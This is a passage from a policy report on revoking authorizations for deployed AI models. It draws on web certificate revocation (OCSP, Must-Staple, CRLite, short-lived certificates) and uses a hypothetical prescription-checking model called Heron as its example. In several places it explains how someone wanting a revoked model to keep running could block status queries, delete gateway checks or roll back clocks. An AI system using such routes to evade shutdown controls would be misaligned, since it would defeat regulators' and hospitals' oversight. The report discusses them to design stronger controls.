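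That testing could be fairly quick. If the weights still have the same hash, the tester can skip the model's basic capabilities and examine only the new safeguards. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's August announcement describes advice from outside experts on the biology classifier but mentions no government test, although the change to that classifier made the model more permissive. Another option comes from medical regulation, where the FDA can approve some future changes to an AI device in advance if the manufacturer sets out what it will change and how it will test the result.

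### What a signature on a model proves

A hash shows that two files are identical, but not who published them. Signing a model links it to its publisher. Meiklejohn and colleagues built a model-signing tool on Sigstore, a service that developers already use to sign open-source software.

To sign Heron, an employee of its developer would log in through an account provider such as Google or Microsoft. The employee's computer would generate a temporary key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority would issue a certificate linking the public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes, so it doesn't need a revocation mechanism. In that time the computer signs the model's hash and sends the signature to a public log, which returns proof of the entry. The developer publishes the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model, and no longer needs the private key. A hospital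 that downloads Heron can then recompute the hash and check the signature, certificate and proof offline.

A successful check shows that someone with control of the developer's account signed these exact files. Because the log is public, the hospital can also tell that it has the same version as everyone else, and the developer can look for signatures it did not make. Impersonation is a real risk. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite an investigation that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, which could have let attackers upload files under other people's names.

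The signature does not show how the developer made the model, what the model does or whether any authority approved it. A thief who takes over the account can produce a genuine signature. A signature, like a web certificate, looks the same after a revocation, so the hospital needs a separate source for the model's current status.

Few publishers have signed their models so far. Hugging Face has offered an older form of signing, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of models on the platform used it. If Hugging Face had refused unsigned models, it would have had to reject almost its entire catalog.

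### Remote attestation and its limits

Customers of a hosted model never receive its files, so they cannot hash them. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, warn that a dishonest provider could replace an audited model with another. Remote attestation lets a computer's hardware report what software the computer is running.

Most servers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. As the server starts, it hashes its basic software and records the hashes in the chip. The chip signs the record with a key that should never leave it, and a remote checker compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the approved software also hashes the model's weights when it loads them, the signed record can cover the model too. This is the closest equivalent to a web server proving that it holds its private key, because it describes the machine at the time of the check.

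Aguirre and Millet describe a prototype from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security. The prototype used the chip to tie a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. It covered only fine-tuning and could not detect whether someone had planted harmful examples in the training data. No third party had audited it, and its developers had not yet tested its resistance to attack.

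Attestation is better at confirming that an approved model is running than at confirming that a revoked one has stopped. Suppose Heron's developer has declared 500 servers, and after a revocation all of them report that they are running a replacement. The revoked model could still be running on a 501st server that the developer never declared. Customers could protect themselves by accepting answers only over a connection tied to an attested machine, but a customer who wanted the revoked model would not take this precaution. The checker must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Tampering is easier when a hospital runs Heron on its own hardware, because the hospital has physical access to the machine.

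### Tying a certificate to its evidence

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, the January 2026 proposal for revocable deployment certificates, focuses on a different link, between a permission and the reasons for it. An auditor would hash each piece of evidence, such as a test report or a monitoring plan, then assemble an "audit package" containing a list of that evidence, a description of the deployment, the test results, the scores and the decision. The signed certificate would include the package's hash, a deployment identifier, the permitted scope, any conditions and an expiry date.

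If Heron harmed a patient, the testing body could not replace an embarrassing test report without detection, because the package would no longer match the certificate. If a laboratory turned out to have invented its results, an authority could also use the hashes to find every authorization that relied on the same report. But the proposal overstates the protection when it claims that a hash mismatch exposes fake audits, because results invented before they are hashed will still match.

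The approval rule also needs correcting. A deployment passes if its scores for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability all reach a threshold. The paper defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on third parties. Under these definitions, with a threshold of 70, a safe version of Heron with a risk score of 10 would fail and a dangerous one with a score of 90 could pass. Elsewhere the paper treats a falling risk score as a deterioration, so higher scores are presumably meant to indicate safer systems.

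The gaps that matter most for revocation are in the certificate. It does not have to contain a hash of the weights, and the proposal includes no check that the system in use is the one the auditor examined. A certificate can become invalid when the system "changes beyond its approved scope", but the paper doesn't explain how large the change must be, so it would not settle whether Fable 5's new classifiers needed approval. The proposal also lets insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each terminate an authorization, without explaining what happens if they disagree.

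The certificate would also include its revocation status, but a copy saved before a revocation would still show the status as valid. A hospital using Heron would have to check the current status through an online service, and the proposal has no rule for what the hospital should do if the service doesn't respond.

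## Why online revocation checks failed on the web

Browser makers and certificate authorities spent years building online services for checking whether a certificate had been revoked. The services gave signed answers and usually worked, but they rarely protected anyone from an attacker, because most browsers loaded the page when no answer came. Refusing to load the page would have caused other problems.

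### Revocation lists and status queries

A certificate authority publishes its signed revocation list at a web address included in each certificate. For each revoked certificate, the list gives the serial number, the time of revocation, and sometimes a reason. It also gives the date when the next list is due. A browser that uses the list downloads it, checks the signature and dates, and searches for the serial number of the certificate it is checking. The browser can reuse the list for other certificates from the same issuer until the next one is due.

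The lists can be large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 of them daily for six months. Half were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and one list from Apple, with over 2.6 million entries, was 76 megabytes. To check one certificate, a browser would have to download the whole list before showing the page.

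The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser check the status of a single certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number and a fingerprint of the issuer's name and key to the authority's status server. The server replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually in less than a kilobyte. The authority, or a server it designates, signs the reply, which normally includes an expiry time so that the browser can reuse it until then.

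According to APNIC, a "good" response to an online revocation check means only that the authority has not revoked a certificate with that serial number, and doesn't prove that the authority ever issued one. The response usually comes from the authority's latest revocation list, so it may already be out of date when it arrives.

Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, explain why a relying party needs recent evidence that nobody has revoked a certificate. A signature permanently proves that the issuer vouched for the certificate on a certain date, but the certificate can be revoked at any moment after that. Under their rule, the relying party chooses a maximum age *d* for the evidence and, at time *t*, accepts the certificate only if the latest confirmation dates from *t − d* or later. If *d* is one day, a confirmation from noon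 on Monday is good until noon on Tuesday. A shorter period reduces the risk of accepting a revoked certificate but requires more queries, and an infinite one means never checking.

Li and Feigenbaum argue that whoever would be harmed by wrongly accepting a certificate should choose *d*. On the web, that is usually the visitor, but the certificate authority decides how long its answers are valid. For *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues queried 536 status servers in 2018 and found that the median answer was valid for about a week. About 2% of the servers issued answers valid for more than a month, and the longest was valid for 1,251 days.

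Revocation lists and online status servers could also disagree. Chung and colleagues took 728,261 certificates that appeared on revocation lists and checked their status with the matching servers. For seven of the 1,193 lists, the server gave a status other than revoked for at least one certificate. Two certificate authorities explained that they kept separate databases for their lists and their online answers. An AI regulator that publishes a register and also runs a status server could easily make the same mistake.

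### The argument against failing open

A browser fails open if it loads the page when it can't learn a certificate's status, and fails closed if it refuses. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, argued on the blog ImperialViolet that a fail-open check is worthless. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The argument has three premises:

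1. A revoked certificate endangers a visitor only if an attacker is using it, typically a thief with a copy of the site's private key. To use it, the attacker must be able to intercept the visitor's traffic to the site.
2. An attacker who can do that can almost always intercept the visitor's traffic to the status server too, and block the query.
3. A fail-open browser that gets no answer loads the page.

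The check therefore fails in nearly every case where there is an attacker to stop.

Langley tested the third premise in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) with a small program that passed a browser's traffic through to websites but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari loaded the page normally. Firefox only removed the special marking it gave to sites whose owners had passed extra identity checks. On Windows and Mac, Chrome showed a minor warning symbol that Langley expected many people to ignore.

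Whether the second premise holds depends on where the attacker is. Someone running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot handles all of the victim's traffic, and so does a government that controls the cables into a country. But an attacker close to the website's own servers may see only traffic to that site. In 2011, Langley accepted that revocation would work in this case, because visitors could still reach the status server and learn that the certificate was revoked.

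Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives two replies to that exception. First, the attacker could save a "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the stolen certificate until the answer expired. Second, an attacker who controlled traffic to the site could pass a certificate authority's test of who controls the domain and get a new certificate. If the real owner had that one revoked, the attacker could go to another authority. These replies show that revocation is a weak defense against someone who has taken over a site's traffic, but the check would still stop a thief who had only the old certificate, once any saved answer had expired.

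Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* raises another exception. If a browser has already downloaded a revocation list on a safe network, an attacker on a hotel network can't remove it. The list helps only if the authority revoked the certificate before the download. In *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley replied that browsers seldom had the right list, because they preferred OCSP. The Windows software that several browsers used downloaded a list only after storing 50 OCSP answers for the same issuer, and authorities split their lists into parts to save bandwidth. Langley concluded that the exception was an argument for sending lists to browsers in advance.

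Langley did accept that fail-open checks are useful for signed programs and documents. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling that person's network. If the computer checks whether the signing certificate has been revoked, the attacker must also block the check, which is much harder. The same reasoning applies to signed model files. Someone who persuades a hospital to install a revoked copy of Heron, the imaginary prescription checker, may not control the hospital's internet connection.

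### Why browsers did not fail closed

If browsers had refused every certificate whose status they could not confirm, an attacker would have gained nothing by blocking the status query. But one broken status server could then have made thousands of working websites unreachable. Langley imagined a large certificate authority corrupting its database and needing six hours to rebuild it. Sites might respond to such an outage by giving up encrypted connections altogether. Attackers could also cause an outage by flooding a status server with traffic, and the authorities would have to pay for extra capacity to withstand it.

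Status server outages were common. From 25 April to 4 September 2018, Chung and colleagues sent 14,634 queries an hour to 536 status servers from each of six cities and regions. Of these servers, 36.8% had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. On the first day, servers run by the certificate authority Comodo failed for two hours when queried from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. About 163,000 of the million most popular websites relied on those servers. If browsers in those places had required a status answer before connecting, they would have blocked any of these sites for which they had no stored answer.

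Public Wi-Fi was another obstacle. A hotel network often sends new users to an encrypted sign-in page and blocks everything else, including the certificate status server, until they sign in. A fail-closed browser would refuse to load the sign-in page because it couldn't check the page's certificate, so the guest couldn't get online.

Online checks also slowed browsing. Langley reported in 2012 that a successful OCSP check took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. This objection weakened as authorities began to deliver most answers through networks of servers close to users. Chung and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found a median of 20 milliseconds.

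Fast answers did not solve the privacy problem. With each query, the authority learns the visitor's internet address and which site's certificate the visitor is checking. According to APNIC, the authority Let's Encrypt was receiving about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at the start of 2025. Storing answers reduces the number of queries, but the authority still sees the first one.

Some people thought browser makers exaggerated these difficulties. *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, by GRC, a software company that campaigned for stricter checks, reports that its staff had used Firefox's optional fail-closed setting since it appeared without any problems. That shows the setting worked for some people, but a browser maker has to consider hundreds of millions of users, including those in hotels. Liu and colleagues made a stronger case. They pointed out that authorities could make outages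 rarer by copying their answers to many servers, and that customers would pressure unreliable authorities if browsers began refusing their certificates.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, one major browser, Internet Explorer 11, rejected a website's certificate when it could not find out whether the certificate had been revoked. But when Chung and colleagues tested the same version in 2018 with a certificate that required an attached status answer, the browser opened the page without one and did not request the status itself.

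### OCSP stapling and Must-Staple

With stapling, the website's server queries the authority instead of the visitor doing so. It gets an OCSP answer in advance and sends, or "staples", it with the certificate. The visitor no longer has to wait for the authority or reveal anything to it, and the check works on a hotel network. If the status server goes down for an hour, the site can keep using its stored answer. The authority signs the answer, so the site can't forge it.

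Stapling alone does not stop a thief, who can present the stolen certificate with no answer attached. A fail-open browser will accept it. An extension called Must-Staple closes this gap by adding an instruction to the certificate for the browser to reject it unless a valid answer comes with it. The authority's signature covers the instruction, so a thief can't remove it. The thief can still use a saved "good" answer, but only until it expires, normally within days.

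Must-Staple lets a site choose strict checking without imposing it on other sites, but very few sites did so. Chung and colleagues found the instruction in 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates in April 2018, or about 0.03%. Only 100 of those 29,709 belonged to the million most popular sites.

The researchers then tested whether browsers obeyed the instruction. They obtained a Must-Staple certificate for their own website and turned stapling off, so a correct browser should have refused to connect. They tried 16 combinations of browser and operating system, and only Firefox on desktop computers and Android refused. A site that adopted Must-Staple would therefore have protected only visitors using Firefox on those platforms.

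The site also risked losing those Firefox visitors. Chung and colleagues found that neither Apache nor Nginx, two of the most popular web servers, fetched an answer from the authority before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait, while Nginx sent the certificate without an answer, so Firefox would reject it. If Apache couldn't renew an answer, it discarded the old one even if it was still valid. Apache also kept sending answers after they had expired. A short outage at the authority could therefore take the site offline for Firefox users, although the stored answer should have prevented this.

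Linss (2018) reported turning off Must-Staple in a website's certificate until a problem was resolved, and expected the site to work again. In a discussion titled *Feature request*, a developer on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, wrote that user data showed Must-Staple was "not quite ready for prime time". Another participant argued that the choice should belong to the site's operator, who could judge whether its answers were reliable, and asked whether the data were public.

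Chung and colleagues were more optimistic. They thought the status servers were already reliable enough, because most answers stayed valid for about a week and most outages lasted a few hours. A few large authorities, browser makers and server developers could have fixed the remaining problems, but they did not do so in time. Certificate authorities have since begun to abandon OCSP.

### Measurements after Heartbleed

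Even a perfect check depends on someone revoking the certificate. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether site owners did this. The bug let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, possibly including the site's private key, without leaving a trace. When the bug became public on 7 April 2014, every affected site needed to update its software, get a certificate for a new key and have the old certificate revoked.

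In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked certificates from the million most popular sites, using roughly weekly scans of the internet from October 2013 to the end of April 2014. To find servers that owners had already repaired, they looked for a combination of features found only in certain versions of OpenSSL. This method identified 98.1% of the servers they tested that another team had confirmed as vulnerable.

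"Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed" found 107,712 certificates whose keys attackers could have stolen through the Heartbleed bug. Three weeks after the bug was announced, about 10% of these certificates were still on vulnerable servers, so most owners had updated their software. But owners had not replaced 73% of the certificates, and 87% remained unrevoked. Of the old certificates that owners replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% were still valid. A thief with the key could keep using those until they expired, which for a fifth of them was at least two years away. In 4.1% of the replacements, the owner reused the old key, so a stolen key would also work with the new certificate.

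Revocations fell sharply on each of the three weekends after the announcement, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people were site owners or staff at the authorities. The authorities' publishing schedule was not the main cause, since 95% of the revocation lists were less than 24 hours old when downloaded. The researchers also couldn't show how many keys attackers had stolen, but owners had to assume theirs were among them because nobody could detect a theft.

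Liu and colleagues studied revocation at every step from the website's owner to the browser. They examined 5.07 million valid certificates from 74 internet scans and checked their status daily. By March 2015, authorities had revoked over 8% of unexpired certificates, up from just over 1% before Heartbleed, the bug that led to most of the revocations. Websites were still using some of the revoked certificates, including one on an Apple server, apparently because administrators had failed to install the replacement on every machine.

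The researchers ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system, varying the length of the certificate chain, the type of revocation check, and whether the status server responded. No browser passed every test in its default settings, and no mobile browser checked for revocation at all. Android's standard browser and Chrome for Android both requested a stapled response from the site, then opened the page even if the response showed that the certificate was revoked. Checking a stapled response needs no extra connection, so saving bandwidth can't explain why these browsers ignored it.

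Liu and colleagues describe a cycle in which site administrators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and the small number of revocations gave browser makers little reason to check.

### Who pays for a refusal

If a browser maker adopts strict checks and a status server goes down, the user sees a page that won't open in that browser but opens normally in another. The user will probably blame the browser, and may switch. The authority whose server failed loses little unless its customers complain. When a strict check stops an attack, the site's owner and the visitor benefit, though the visitor may never know about it.

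Must-Staple let a website decide whether browsers should refuse a connection that came without a revocation status. Websites benefit from stopping impostors, but they also lost visitors if their authority, their server software or a visitor's browser failed. If a rule had made all browsers start refusing such connections at the same time, no browser would have lost users to a more lenient one. But until the authorities improved their servers, every outage of their status services would have blocked access to websites.

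An AI gateway would face a similar choice. Suppose a group of hospitals sends all its requests to Heron through one gateway, which opens 250 sessions an hour. Before each session, the gateway checks the regulator's status server to see whether Heron is still authorized. On Monday the status server breaks down for two hours while Heron's authorization is still valid. On Tuesday at 9:00 the regulator revokes the authorization, and at the same moment someone who wants Heron to keep running starts blocking the gateway's queries.

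| Gateway's rule | Monday's outage | Tuesday's block |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | No sessions refused | Heron keeps running until someone discovers the block |
| Fail closed, with a new answer for each session | 500 sessions refused | Heron stops at 9:00 |
| Fail closed, with answers valid for 24 hours and renewed hourly | No sessions refused | Heron stops by 9:00 on Wednesday |

Under the third rule, the gateway would normally learn of a revocation within an hour. The 24-hour limit matters only when renewals fail. In the worst case, the hospitals would run 6,000 more sessions on a revoked model, which may be acceptable if the fault is minor but not if the model approves fatal doses. The regulator could set a shorter limit for more dangerous systems, but it would then have to repair its status server faster. A short limit also makes the server a more attractive target, because anyone who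 keeps it offline for longer than the limit can shut Heron down in every hospital.

Langley's argument applies fully to Tuesday's block but only partly to AI revocation in general. A revoked certificate is dangerous when an attacker uses it, but a faulty Heron can harm patients without an attacker. If nobody is interfering with the network, a fail-open gateway will miss the revocation only during an outage. Fail-open checks are therefore useful for recalling a defective model from cooperative customers, but they don't stop a developer or hospital that is determined to keep using it.

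A browser's revocation check protects its user from someone else's server, but a developer that runs its own gateway may not need to block the check, because it can delete it. The gateway should therefore belong to a company that would face consequences for ignoring a revocation, such as a cloud platform that could lose its own license or be sued.

The regulator could also adapt stapling. Heron's developer would fetch a signed status answer every hour and attach it to each session, and the hospitals' gateway would refuse any session without a current answer. The regulator would no longer see when each hospital used the model, and the developer would have a strong commercial reason to keep fetching the answers. After a revocation, the developer could reuse the last good answer only until it expired.

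The hospitals would still have to enforce the rule, as Firefox did and the other browsers did not. They would be more willing to enforce it if they had a fallback after a refusal. Unlike a browser, which can offer its user little besides an error page, a hospital can have its pharmacists check prescriptions by hand until the gateway receives a valid answer.

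## Pushed lists and short validity periods

Browsers now mostly avoid checking a certificate's status while a page is loading. Browser makers send them revocation data in advance, so an attacker with a stolen key cannot hide an earlier revocation by blocking the network during the attack. Certificate authorities have also begun issuing certificates that expire so soon that revoking them matters less. An AI regulator could use both methods. With short validity periods, an authorization to deploy a model would soon lapse unless the regulator renewed it.

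### Chrome's CRLSets and Mozilla's OneCRL

Google collects revocation lists from certificate authorities and sends a selection of the entries, called a CRLSet, to every copy of Chrome. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts recent CRLSets at 600 kilobytes and about 35,000 certificates, roughly 1% of the four million revocations then in force.

Many site owners revoke a certificate simply because they have replaced it, so the missing 99% may matter less than it seems. In 2024 Google began adding certificates that authorities had revoked for "key compromise" to Chrome's list, the CRLSet, and said Chrome should block them within 24 to 48 hours. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, counted 28,575 such revocations on 16 October 2024, when the CRLSet contained 28,669 certificates. The figures are so close that the list probably consisted mainly of certificates whose keys had been reported compromised.

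Mozilla objects that the stated reasons for revocation are unreliable. About half of all revocations have no reason code, and some owners may not want to disclose a theft. Google also doesn't publish how it selects entries, so its list is hard to check from outside. In April 2026 APNIC read the list with a public tool and found only 1,081 entries, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's figure.

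Mozilla has its own list, OneCRL, for revoking the certificates that authorities use to sign other certificates. Revoking one of these disables every website certificate that depends on it. OneCRL is easy to distribute because it has only about 1,600 entries and changes slowly.

### How CRLite compresses the full list

*CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues) proposed sending every revocation to every browser. Ordinary revocation lists are too large for this. Mozilla counted about 3,000, totaling 300 megabytes, and a browser would have to download them repeatedly to stay current.

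CRLite uses the public logs in which certificates must appear before major browsers accept them. A central server can find nearly every valid certificate in these logs. It then only has to send browsers enough data to determine whether each existing certificate has been revoked, rather than the serial numbers of the revoked ones.

Suppose there are *n* certificates, of which *r* are revoked. The data must distinguish the actual set of revoked certificates from every other possible set of that size, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets. When *r* is much smaller than *n*, this is approximately:

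bits needed ≈ r·log₂(n/r) + 1.44r = r·log₂(e·n/r)

For ten million revoked certificates among a billion, the formula gives about 8.1 bits per revoked certificate, or 10 megabytes in total. A plain list of their serial numbers would take 180 megabytes if each number were 18 bytes long, like the one on APNIC's test certificate.

Schanck's design, the clubcard, comes close to this minimum by using two tables of bits. With the same numbers, it works as follows:

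1. The server fills the first table so that a calculation using a revoked certificate's issuer and serial number always produces six zeros. A good certificate produces six zeros only by chance, about once in 64 times. This table takes about 60 million bits, six for each revoked certificate.
2. The server runs the calculation on all one billion certificates. The ten million revoked ones produce six zeros, and so do about 15.5 million good ones.
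3. The server fills a second table, with about one bit for each of these 25.5 million certificates, so that a second calculation gives 0 for the revoked ones and 1 for the good ones.

The tables take up about 85.5 million bits, or 10.7 megabytes. The browser rejects a certificate only if both calculations give zeros. The server has already found and corrected the false alarms, so the answer is right for every certificate the server knew about. The browser does both calculations itself, so the check doesn't reveal to anyone else which site the user is visiting.

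Real clubcards can be smaller than the formula's minimum. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's server had records of 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. The formula gives a minimum of about 8.8 megabytes for these numbers, but the clubcard was 7.0 megabytes. The formula assumes that every certificate is equally likely to be revoked, but some issuers revoke far more than others, so Schanck encoded each issuer's certificates separately. If one issuer had half of the billion certificates in the example and all ten million revocations, the other half would need almost no space, and the minimum would fall from 10.1 to 8.8 megabytes.

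A large incident could undo some of this saving. Schanck considers an authority that has 180 million certificates and normally adds 0.29 megabytes to the clubcard. If it revoked a random half of its certificates, it would add about 25 megabytes. Revoking every certificate it issued in a single week would add roughly 10 megabytes under the current design, and much less if the server also grouped certificates by expiry date.

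### Firefox's rollout

An earlier version of CRLite needed an 18-megabyte download about every ten days, plus 800 kilobytes of updates a day. Schanck gives this as one reason Mozilla had never turned it on for all Firefox users. Using clubcards, Mozilla enabled CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, in 2025, and later extended it to Android. Desktop users download a 4-megabyte file every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours, an average of 300 kilobytes a day. That is half the bandwidth Mozilla reports for Chrome's CRLSets, although CRLite aims to include every revocation.

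Firefox also set up secure connections faster because it made fewer online queries. The median setup time fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%.

The list still misses some certificates. In a test version of Firefox, CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates outside its coverage, which Schanck thinks were probably a mix of new certificates and ones from private authorities. A log may take 24 hours to publish a new certificate, so the server may not have the latest ones. Schanck also notes that certificates are most likely to be revoked soon after they are issued, when the list may not yet cover them. Mozilla announced that from Firefox 142 the browser would stop making online checks for certificates that verify only control of a domain, so those certificates no longer have that fallback.

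In April 2026, APNIC revoked its own test certificate, waited 48 hours and opened the site in Firefox, Chrome and Safari. All three loaded the page. Chrome's result is understandable, since Google selects which revocations go on Chrome's list and nobody had stolen this certificate's key. Firefox's result is harder to explain, because CRLite should have covered the certificate by then. APNIC did not establish why it failed. A single test can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a complete list on the server doesn't guarantee that a particular browser will refuse a revoked certificate.

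### A list of revoked AI models

A list of revoked models would be much smaller than a list of revoked web certificates. If each model were identified by a typical 32-byte cryptographic hash, a list of 10,000 would take 320 kilobytes, about as much revocation data as Firefox downloads in a day. A hospital could fetch the whole list every hour without compressing it. Unlike CRLite's method, a plain list also wouldn't require a register of every valid model.

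The harder problems are recognizing altered copies, whose hashes no longer match, and getting the software that runs models to check the list and refuse to start any model on it. Google and Mozilla can enforce their lists on the web because they supply both the list and the browser, and update both automatically.

Ochtman's *Upki* reports that Linux programs other than browsers still do not check whether website certificates have been revoked. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, funded a tool that brings Mozilla's revocation data to these programs. According to *upki preview for ubuntu* (2026), the tool was experimental as of July 2026, nine years after Larisch and colleagues published CRLite. A hospital that runs its own copy of Heron may depend on similar software, which has no browser maker to build in the check.

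The regulator could also copy OneCRL by listing testing bodies as well as models. If investigators found that a body had invented its test results, one entry could stop software from accepting any authorization that body had signed.

### Six-day certificates and the end of OCSP

In 2011 Adam Langley, the Google engineer who had criticized online checks, proposed certificates that lasted only a few days. In a passage that APNIC quotes, he wrote that to revoke one, an authority could "just stop renewing it". Websites would fetch new certificates automatically, and browsers would need no separate revocation check. If the authority's servers failed for six hours, few people would notice, because the current certificates would still be valid.

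The idea of short-lived certificates may be older. A reader commenting on APNIC's article recalled that in the late 1990s VeriSign intended certificates for mobile phones to last 48 hours and be renewed daily, because the phones couldn't handle revocation lists.

Website certificates have moved slowly toward shorter validity periods. When Helme described the early version of Mozilla's system in *CRLite finally a fix for broken revocation*, a certificate could last 825 days, and the limit was soon to fall to 398. The CA/Browser Forum's current limit of 200 days will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. De Wet reported in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of that schedule, with 45-day certificates from May 2026.

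Let's Encrypt had already gone further for websites that wanted it, and in January 2026 it made certificates lasting 160 hours, just over six days, available to everyone. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* gives as one reason that revocation is unreliable, so if someone steals a key, many users remain vulnerable until the certificate expires. The 160-hour length leaves a margin below the industry's seven-day limit for a "short-lived" certificate. In a forum thread, *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"*, Let's Encrypt explained that it wanted to allow for errors in calculating dates. It had once issued 90-day certificates that lasted one second too long.

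The six-day certificates are optional, and the authority has said it has no plan to make them the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. A website needs at least 55 of them a year, so renewing them by hand would be impractical.

Let's Encrypt has also shut down its OCSP service. On 7 May 2025 it stopped putting the service's address in new certificates and began rejecting requests for Must-Staple certificates. It turned off the servers on 6 August, once all certificates pointing to them had expired. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists, which browser makers can collect and compress.

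Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, postponed the removal of OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to move away from it (*October 2025*, 2025). An AI regulator that replaced one status system with another would have to run both for a while to avoid cutting off users whose software still depended on the old one.

### Who decides how recent the evidence must be

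In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued for replacing revocation lists with fresh certificates. He reasoned that the person who accepts a certificate bears the risk of a wrong decision, so they should decide how recent the evidence must be. For example, an electronic lock on a sensitive room might require proof from the past day that someone still works for the company. The lock can't apply that rule if the company publishes its revocation list once a week.

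Rivest thinks the certificate's holder should obtain the evidence, and considers a newly issued certificate the simplest kind. An employee fired yesterday could still show last month's certificate, but couldn't get one dated today. The lock would only need to check the date, without searching for revocations.

For issuers that can't promise a certificate will stay correct for its whole life, Rivest suggests three phases. The issuer first guarantees the certificate, then considers it probably valid, and finally treats it as expired. People could accept a "probable" certificate when little is at stake and ask for a newer one when the risk is higher. Rivest handles stolen keys separately, through agencies that would issue a certificate of health stating that nobody had reported the key lost or stolen.

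McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, argue that lists are the most efficient method in some settings. Li and Feigenbaum give the example of a company's internal server that checks many employees' certificates and can download one list instead of making every employee fetch a new proof. Lists suit shoppers' browsers less well, because each browser checks only a few certificates.

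McDaniel and Rubin also dispute who bears the risk. When a customer sends a credit card number to an impostor's shop, the law or the card company limits the customer's loss, while the real shop's reputation suffers. Li and Feigenbaum answer that the theft of the shop's key damages its reputation before any customer is deceived. They add that neither the shop nor the certificate authority can force the customer to check. An insurer that covers the customer's losses can limit the age of the evidence and, before paying a claim, demand proof that the customer observed that limit.

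With Heron, the hospital accepts the authorization, but a patient suffers if the model approves a dangerous dose. A busy hospital might prefer to accept old authorizations because that causes fewer interruptions. Rivest's argument therefore supports letting someone who represents patients, probably the regulator, set the maximum age. Hospitals and their insurers could still choose a stricter limit.

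Rivest's phases could also apply to what Heron may do. For the first day after a renewal, it might approve routine prescriptions. For the rest of the week, it might only flag possible problems for a pharmacist, who would make each decision.

### The exposure window

How long people remain at risk from a stolen key or a faulty model depends on three stages:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect

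Short validity periods and pushed lists mainly shorten the last stage. The first three rows of the table show how long a browser keeps accepting a certificate after the authority decides to revoke it, if the browser never receives the revocation. The figures assume that the website replaces each certificate when it expires, and that the decision is equally likely to come at any point in the certificate's validity period.

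| Method | Longest time to take effect | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 398-day certificate | 398 days | 199 days |
| 47-day certificate | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Six-day certificate (160 hours) | 6 days 16 hours | 3 days 8 hours |
| List sent to browsers every 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |

The last row includes only the wait for the browser's next update. If an authority publishes its own list once a day and the browser maker processes it every six hours, the longest total wait approaches two days.

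APNIC doubts that cutting certificates from 90 days to 45 will help much, since attackers can now do their damage in minutes. None of the methods in the table would stop a thief who finishes within the hour, but shorter periods do limit thieves who keep using a stolen key. If the owner takes 20 days to discover a theft and the authority takes one more day to act, the average exposure is 220 days with a 398-day certificate, about 45 with a 47-day one and about 24 with a six-day one. With a list sent every 12 hours, it is just over 21 days. Finding the theft sooner would then reduce exposure far more than sending the list more often.

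Expiry can also protect a website whose owner never discovers that its key has been stolen. If the site's software creates a new key at each renewal, the stolen key works only with the old certificate, which soon expires. But if the site keeps the same key, the thief can use it with the new certificate, which is public. Renewing a faulty AI model's authorization likewise leaves the fault in place, so expiry will not stop the model unless someone finds the fault.

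### An AI authorization that lapses unless renewed

Suppose the testing body still tests Heron once a year, but also issues a signed permit every day that is valid for seven days. The hospitals' gateway does not open a session without a valid permit. To withdraw Heron, the body stops issuing permits. The model then stops at every hospital using the gateway within seven days, even if the hospitals never receive an order to stop using it.

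A lost revocation message can leave a dangerous model running, whereas a model with a renewable permit eventually stops if the renewal message is lost. Someone who wants Heron to keep running therefore gains nothing by blocking the gateway's connection. They could still remove the check or set back the clock on a machine they control, so some proposals put the renewable license in the chip.

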